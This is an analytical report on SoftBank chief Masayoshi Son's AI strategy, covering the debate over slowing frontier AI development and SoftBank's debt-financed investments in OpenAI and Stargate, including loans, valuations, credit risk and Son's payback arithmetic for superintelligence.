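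The analogy has more merit than this suggests. Some traffic rules didn't have to wait for a disaster, since drivers obviously need to agree on a side of the road, and governments license new aircraft and nuclear plants before anyone uses them. AI companies can also learn from the smaller failures of weaker systems, of which there were many in 2026. How much that helps depends on whether weak systems fail in similar ways to strong ones. According to 报刊文摘, David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's framework for assessing severe risks, resigned and argued in *The Atlantic* that the company's habit of releasing models and fixing them afterwards was no longer adequate.

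### The slowdown debate

By the time of the podcast, several of the people building the most advanced AI had called for a slower pace. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed that call, as did Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, according to Axios (December 2026). The podcast's host told Son that OpenAI itself had said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed. Son replied that he was against slowing down.

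On this question, Son publicly disagrees with Altman, the head of OpenAI, the company he has invested in most heavily. SoftBank would probably lose money in a slowdown, but so would OpenAI, and Altman still backed the call for one.

Son's disagreement is narrower than it sounds, at least with Amodei, who opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, which Son could accept as traffic rules. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, which would interrupt the process by which Son expects AI to become ASI. Even if each model were twice as smart as the last, reaching ASI would take 13 or 14 generations, and the waits between them would alone take longer than the two years that Son's June 2026 forecast allowed for the whole process.

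Son's claim that progress is the solution is true of some dangers, since programmers can use a better AI to repair the flaws that a hostile one would attack. But a company can slow its work on making AI more powerful while continuing its work on making AI safe. Son would need to show that safety research keeps up when both go at full speed, and according to the host, OpenAI had said that it had not kept up.

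Son's own letters contain a better argument. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, and if ASI would prevent those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 10 million more of them. The case for delay then depends on how much risk it removes. Counting only people now alive, a delay that led to 10 million deaths would still be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of AI killing all 8 billion by more than about one in 800. If ASI could prevent every death from any cause, some 60 million a year, the threshold would be about one in 130. Someone who thinks the danger is real but tiny could therefore reasonably agree with Son. Agreeing is harder for someone who believes, as he said in Kyoto, that powerful AI is a far greater threat than conflict between people.

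Another common objection to slowing down is that less careful rivals would overtake those who did. Son can't easily raise it, because he says that countries can and must cooperate to control AI. If they can do that, they can presumably also agree on how fast to develop it.

Son could have made SoftBank's investments conditional on safety. The only condition he describes in his three letters concerns corporate structure. In 2025 SoftBank agreed to invest up to $30 billion in OpenAI if the company completed a recapitalization, a change in how it divides its profits, and only $10 billion if it missed the deadline. He mentions no safety condition, such as a payment that depends on outside tests of a model, but investment contracts are mostly private, so one may exist. According to Constantin, SoftBank finished paying OpenAI a further $30 billion in October 2026, the same month that Son gave his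 warning in Kyoto.

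## The investments in OpenAI and Stargate

SoftBank made the last payment for its newest block of OpenAI shares on 1 October 2026. By then it had invested $64.6 billion in the company for a stake of about 13 percent, according to 新浪网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). The share price rose more than fivefold between the first payment and the last.

| When SoftBank paid | Amount | Value of OpenAI, including new money |
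|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $0.5 billion | $157 billion |
| By March 2025 | A further $1.7 billion | About $157 billion |
| April 2025 | $7.5 billion | $300 billion |
| December 2025 | $22.5 billion | $300 billion |
| 1 April, 1 July and 1 October 2026 | $10 billion each time | $852 billion |

These payments add up to $62.2 billion. SoftBank probably spent the other $2.4 billion on shares it bought from OpenAI employees in October 2025, in a sale that valued OpenAI at $500 billion.

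In the spring of 2025, SoftBank committed to invest up to $30 billion in OpenAI. Headlines put the figure at $40 billion, which was the size of the whole funding round, including about $10 billion that SoftBank arranged for other investors to supply. SoftBank paid a quarter of its commitment at first. Most of the rest depended on OpenAI completing its recapitalization by the end of the year, which it did in October.

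SoftBank has paid $64.6 billion for 13 percent of OpenAI, an average price of about $500 billion for the whole company. Before interest, it makes a profit if OpenAI is worth more than that.

### How SoftBank raised the money

In the year to March 2026, SoftBank invested $44.0 billion, including its payments to OpenAI and the purchase of the chip designer Ampere. It raised $49.6 billion by selling holdings and issuing bonds, and arranged $15.0 billion of bridge loans, which are short-term loans later replaced with longer ones. The holdings it sold included its entire stake in Nvidia, sold for $5.83 billion in October 2025, as Jiji Press reported in *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025). SoftBank had bought that stake after its Vision Fund sold all its Nvidia shares in 2019. Son said in December 2025 that he had not wanted to sell a single share but needed the money for OpenAI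 and other projects.

SoftBank borrowed to pay for the 2026 shares. It arranged a $40 billion bridge loan in March 2026, due a year later. By July it had drawn $20 billion and planned to draw another $10 billion in October. In September it took a two-year loan of $11.9 billion from about 20 banks, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026). The same month it sold a record high-yield bond, a type that credit agencies rate below investment grade and that pays more interest to compensate for the risk. 虎嗅网's *孙正义的保险丝快断了* (2026) gives 9.75 percent as the highest rate on SoftBank's new bonds.

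A debt at 9.75 percent doubles in about seven and a half years if the borrower adds the interest to it. OpenAI pays no dividend, so shares bought with money borrowed at that rate have to double over the same period for SoftBank to break even. Yoshimitsu Goto, SoftBank's chief financial officer, is not worried. He wrote in July that the returns on investments such as Alibaba and Arm had far exceeded the cost of borrowing. They did, but those are the two best investments SoftBank ever made, and its returns on WeWork fell short of that cost.

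SoftBank has also borrowed $10 billion through what it calls a loan using OpenAI shares. Singh (2026), in *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?*, writes that the formal collateral is a cash account, not the shares, but that SoftBank may have to add cash or repay the loan early if the shares lose a lot of value. Lenders had earlier cut a planned loan from $10 billion to $6 billion because they could not work out what a private company like OpenAI was worth, according to reports cited in July by 董 (2026) in *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为“信用风险”*.

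### The record profit

SoftBank's net profit of ¥5.0 trillion for the year to March 2026 was the largest any Japanese company had recorded. SoftBank Group's *ソフトバンクグループレポート 2026* (2026) gives investment gains of ¥7.3 trillion for the year, more than the pre-tax profit of ¥6.1 trillion. OpenAI accounted for ¥2.2 trillion of gains in the first six months, according to Jiji Press.

The full-year figure for OpenAI was probably about three times that. Singh puts SoftBank's total paper gain on OpenAI at about $45 billion (about ¥6.8 trillion at ¥150 to the dollar) by the end of September 2026. SoftBank had probably booked nearly all of it by March, because investors had agreed the price of the 2026 shares by then. On this estimate, SoftBank's gain on OpenAI was larger than its net profit, and without it the company would have made little or no money that year.

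The gain has a real basis, since Amazon and Nvidia bought OpenAI shares in the same round. But both companies sell to OpenAI, which gave them a reason to invest beyond the value of the shares. SoftBank received no cash from the gain, and it could not sell $100 billion of shares in a private company quickly without lowering the price.

Jiji Press's *(Update) SoftBank Group Logs 768-B.-Yen Net Loss for April-Sept* (2026) reported that SoftBank made a net loss in the next half-year, its first for the April–September half in three years.

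### Can SoftBank carry the debt?

SoftBank looks safe by its preferred measure, LTV, which is net debt as a share of the value of its holdings. LTV fell from 17.0 percent at the end of March 2026 to 13.0 percent at the end of June, but only because the holdings rose in price. SoftBank's net debt grew by roughly ¥2.6 trillion in those three months. XTB (2026), a broker, argued in August that such LTV figures did not support many of the claims about tension among lenders to AI companies.

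The July and October payments to OpenAI added about ¥3.2 trillion to both SoftBank's debt and its holdings. At June's prices, that would put its loan-to-value ratio (LTV) at about 16 percent. If Arm then lost half its June value, LTV would rise to about 23 percent. If the OpenAI stake also lost half its value, LTV would reach about 27 percent, above SoftBank's normal limit of 25 percent but below its absolute limit of 35 percent. On these figures, SoftBank could survive a severe fall in its two main holdings.

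SoftBank also has the separate problem of having enough cash when payments are due. It keeps enough to cover two years of bond repayments, but that reserve isn't sized to cover its bridge loan. At the end of March it had ¥3.5 trillion in cash, or about $22 billion, less than the $30 billion it planned to have drawn on the loan by October. It has to refinance the rest by March 2027 or sell assets. 虎嗅网 cited a Bloomberg estimate that SoftBank's cash outflows would exceed its inflows by at least $6 billion in the year to March 2027.

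The rating agency S&P kept SoftBank at BB+, one step below investment grade, in July 2026 and raised its outlook from negative to stable, according to 东方财富网's *标普将软银集团的评级展望从“负面”调整为“稳定” 维持BB+信用评级* (2026). Investors have since become much more pessimistic. On 5 December, the price of five-year credit default swaps, which insure lenders against a default by SoftBank, reached about 585 basis points, the highest since August 2009, according to 凤凰网's *软银信用风险创2009年以来新高，压垮它的是OpenAI* (2026). At that price, insuring $10 million of SoftBank's debt costs $585,000 a year. Under the common assumption that lenders would recover 40 percent of their money after a default, the price implies a nearly 10 percent chance of default each year. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of the swaps charge extra for bearing the risk.

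### Stargate

Son announced Stargate at the White House on 21 January 2025, alongside President Trump, Sam Altman and Larry Ellison, chairman of the software company Oracle. The venture planned to spend $500 billion over four years on American data centers for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. SoftBank was responsible for financing and OpenAI for operations, and Son became chairman. Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, were the other initial backers.

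Elon Musk wrote on X within hours that the partners did not have the money, and that SoftBank had "well under $10B secured". Altman replied that this was wrong. Musk owned a competitor and was suing OpenAI, so he was not neutral, but the partners had not shown where even the first $100 billion would come from. SoftBank has since raised several times Musk's figure. It spent most of that on OpenAI shares, though, and OpenAI can spend the proceeds on things other than data centers, such as salaries.

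Other companies have paid much of the construction cost. The developer Crusoe built the first Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and Oracle was running computers there for OpenAI by September 2025. That month the partners named five more sites, including two that SoftBank was to develop in Lordstown, Ohio, and Milam County, Texas. They said these plans brought Stargate to nearly 7 gigawatts and more than $400 billion of investment over three years, but most of this was still only planned.

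Oracle now bears much of the risk that Son was supposed to take on. OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's $638 billion in contracted business, according to 董. S&P cut Oracle's rating in July 2026, calling OpenAI a key credit risk and warning that Oracle could be left with idle data centers if OpenAI got into trouble. Four days later, S&P improved its outlook on SoftBank. The two decisions are consistent because SoftBank can sell Arm shares to pay its debts, while Oracle has to keep building data centers.

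### Ohio, France and the turbines

SoftBank also has data-center projects of its own in Ohio and France. Singh reports that SB Energy, SoftBank's energy affiliate, expects to build, own and operate 8 gigawatts of capacity at the Ohio project, the PORTS-Pike campus, and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. That is a fiftieth of the 400 gigawatts that Son said ASI would require.

SoftBank plans to pay for such projects mainly with loans that lenders can recover only from the project, so if a data center fails, SoftBank loses only what it put in. This is sensible, but it works best when projects fail for unrelated reasons. If OpenAI could not pay its rent, SoftBank would lose money on the data centers just as its OpenAI shares fell and it had to provide more cash for the loan tied to those shares.

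SoftBank has already had to change its plans, which led to its $3.7 billion charge on power equipment. It had reserved far more turbines than it could use, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Morningstar. Goto said the company had rushed to secure scarce equipment and now needed to reassess whether it had chosen the best options. SoftBank gave few details, so it is unclear whether it dropped whole sites or only some of the turbines.

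### Son's payback argument

In Riyadh in October 2024, Son estimated that ASI would take $9 trillion of total investment. (Reuters printed $900 trillion, about eight times the world's annual output, but other reports and the interview itself give $9 trillion.) He considered this reasonable because he expected ASI to bring in 5 percent of world GDP every year, at profit margins near 50 percent. His 2025 letter puts that 5 percent at ¥1,300 trillion, which is also about $9 trillion and implies a world economy of $180 trillion. Profits would then be $4.5 trillion a year, enough to repay the investment in two years.

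| Assumption | Yearly sales | Yearly profit | Years to repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son's figures | $9 trillion | $4.5 trillion | 2 |
| 2 percent of GDP instead of 5 | $3.6 trillion | $1.8 trillion | 5 |
| 20 percent margin instead of 50 | $9 trillion | $1.8 trillion | 5 |
| 2 percent of GDP and 20 percent margin | $3.6 trillion | $0.72 trillion | 12.5 |
| Cost of $20 trillion instead of $9 trillion | $9 trillion | $4.5 trillion | 4.4 |

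Stargate's partners planned to spend $500 billion on 10 gigawatts, or $50 billion per gigawatt. At that price, Son's 400 gigawatts would cost $20 trillion. His Riyadh estimate works out to less than half as much per gigawatt.

The table leaves out the cost of waiting for profits. Suppose investors want a return of 10 percent a year, and the profits begin five years after they have spent the $9 trillion. They would then need to recover $14.5 trillion, which would take about four years at Son's margin and about 17 years at a margin of 20 percent. With a 20 percent margin and a 2 percent share, they would never recover it, even if ASI arrived on time, because the yearly profit of $0.72 trillion would not cover the 10 percent return on $9 trillion. A delay in ASI would cost still more, since AI chips become outdated within several years and the companies would have to replace many of them.

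The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that sales of AI will equal the current cost of the work it takes over. If AI takes over work that now costs $9 trillion, its makers will collect less than that, because customers will switch only if they save money and AI companies will undercut one another. If customers paid a tenth of what the work used to cost, sales would be $0.9 trillion and repayment would take 20 years at Son's margin. The world would be much richer, but most of the benefit would go to the customers. Son needs ASI to be both very cheap to use and very profitable to sell, which is possible only if few companies can make it.

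In 2026 Son raised his forecasts for both spending and AI's share of the economy, to $5 trillion a year and at least 20 percent of world GDP by 2040 for AI and machines. If world GDP has reached $200 trillion by then, that share would be $40 trillion. A 50 percent profit margin would give profits of $20 trillion, four times the yearly spending. But the new share includes machines such as robots, and manufacturers rarely earn margins of 50 percent. At a 10 percent margin, profits would be $4 trillion, less than the yearly spending.

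### Is it a bubble?

Son told a forum in Tokyo in December 2025 that people who talked of an AI bubble were not smart enough. He argued that if AI and robots took over 10 percent of world GDP, they would bring in $20 trillion a year, so an investment of $10 trillion would pay for itself in six months. That calculation counts all the sales as profit. At his own margin of 50 percent, recovering the investment would take a year.

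A year would still be excellent, but the reply doesn't address whether investors are paying too much, which is what most people mean by a bubble. The internet changed the world economy much as Son expected in 2000, but SoftBank still lost about 99 percent of its market value.

The critics quoted by 虎嗅网 mostly worry about how much SoftBank has staked on a few companies. David Gibson, an analyst at MST Financial, said in October 2026 that SoftBank used to bet on many numbers at the roulette table and now bets only on red or black. James Athey, a bond manager at Marlborough, called its strategy too aggressive and too concentrated. Amir Anvarzadeh, another analyst, advised investors to bet against the shares. These criticisms could be right even if AI does not disappoint. A bet with a 60 percent chance of doubling the stake and a 40 percent chance of losing it is profitable on average, but someone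 who stakes everything on five such bets in a row has only about an 8 percent chance of having anything left.

Analysts at Macquarie were more favorable. In November they told clients that SoftBank's wide exposure to AI had made it more sensitive to the recent fall in AI shares, but that its balance sheet was resilient and the long-term growth of AI would support the company, Morningstar reported. Goto sounded closer to the critics when he said it was not the time to invest aggressively. Less than a month earlier, SoftBank had reportedly been considering buying Allied Universal, an American security company worth tens of billions of dollars.

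### Do the investments need superintelligence?

The OpenAI stake could pay off without ASI if OpenAI became a very successful software company. Suppose OpenAI's revenue reached $200 billion a year, it kept a quarter of that as profit, and investors valued it at 20 times its profit. It would be worth $1 trillion, and 13 percent of it would be worth $130 billion, twice what SoftBank paid. SoftBank would own somewhat less than 13 percent by then, because OpenAI will issue more shares, and SoftBank would also have paid years of interest.

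OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, up from $20 billion at the start of the year, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网). But revenue had barely grown in two months and was nearly 20 percent below the company's forecast for the quarter. Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by July, although that figure includes sales made through cloud companies, which OpenAI doesn't count.

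Even if Son is right about ASI, SoftBank might not profit from its investment in OpenAI. Anthropic or Google might build ASI first, or several companies might build it at about the same time, and competition could drive down their profit margins.

Son's target for SoftBank, a net asset value of ¥1 quadrillion in 2042, is about 14 times the figure for June 2026 and requires growth of nearly 18 percent a year for 16 years. For the OpenAI stake alone to be worth that much, OpenAI would have to be worth about $48 trillion, which is hard to imagine without something like the ASI Son describes.

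SoftBank must repay or refinance the bridge loan by March 2027, more than a year before the earliest date Son has forecast for ASI. Altman has ruled out a stock-market listing for OpenAI in 2026, so SoftBank cannot raise the money by selling OpenAI shares on a public market until at least 2027.
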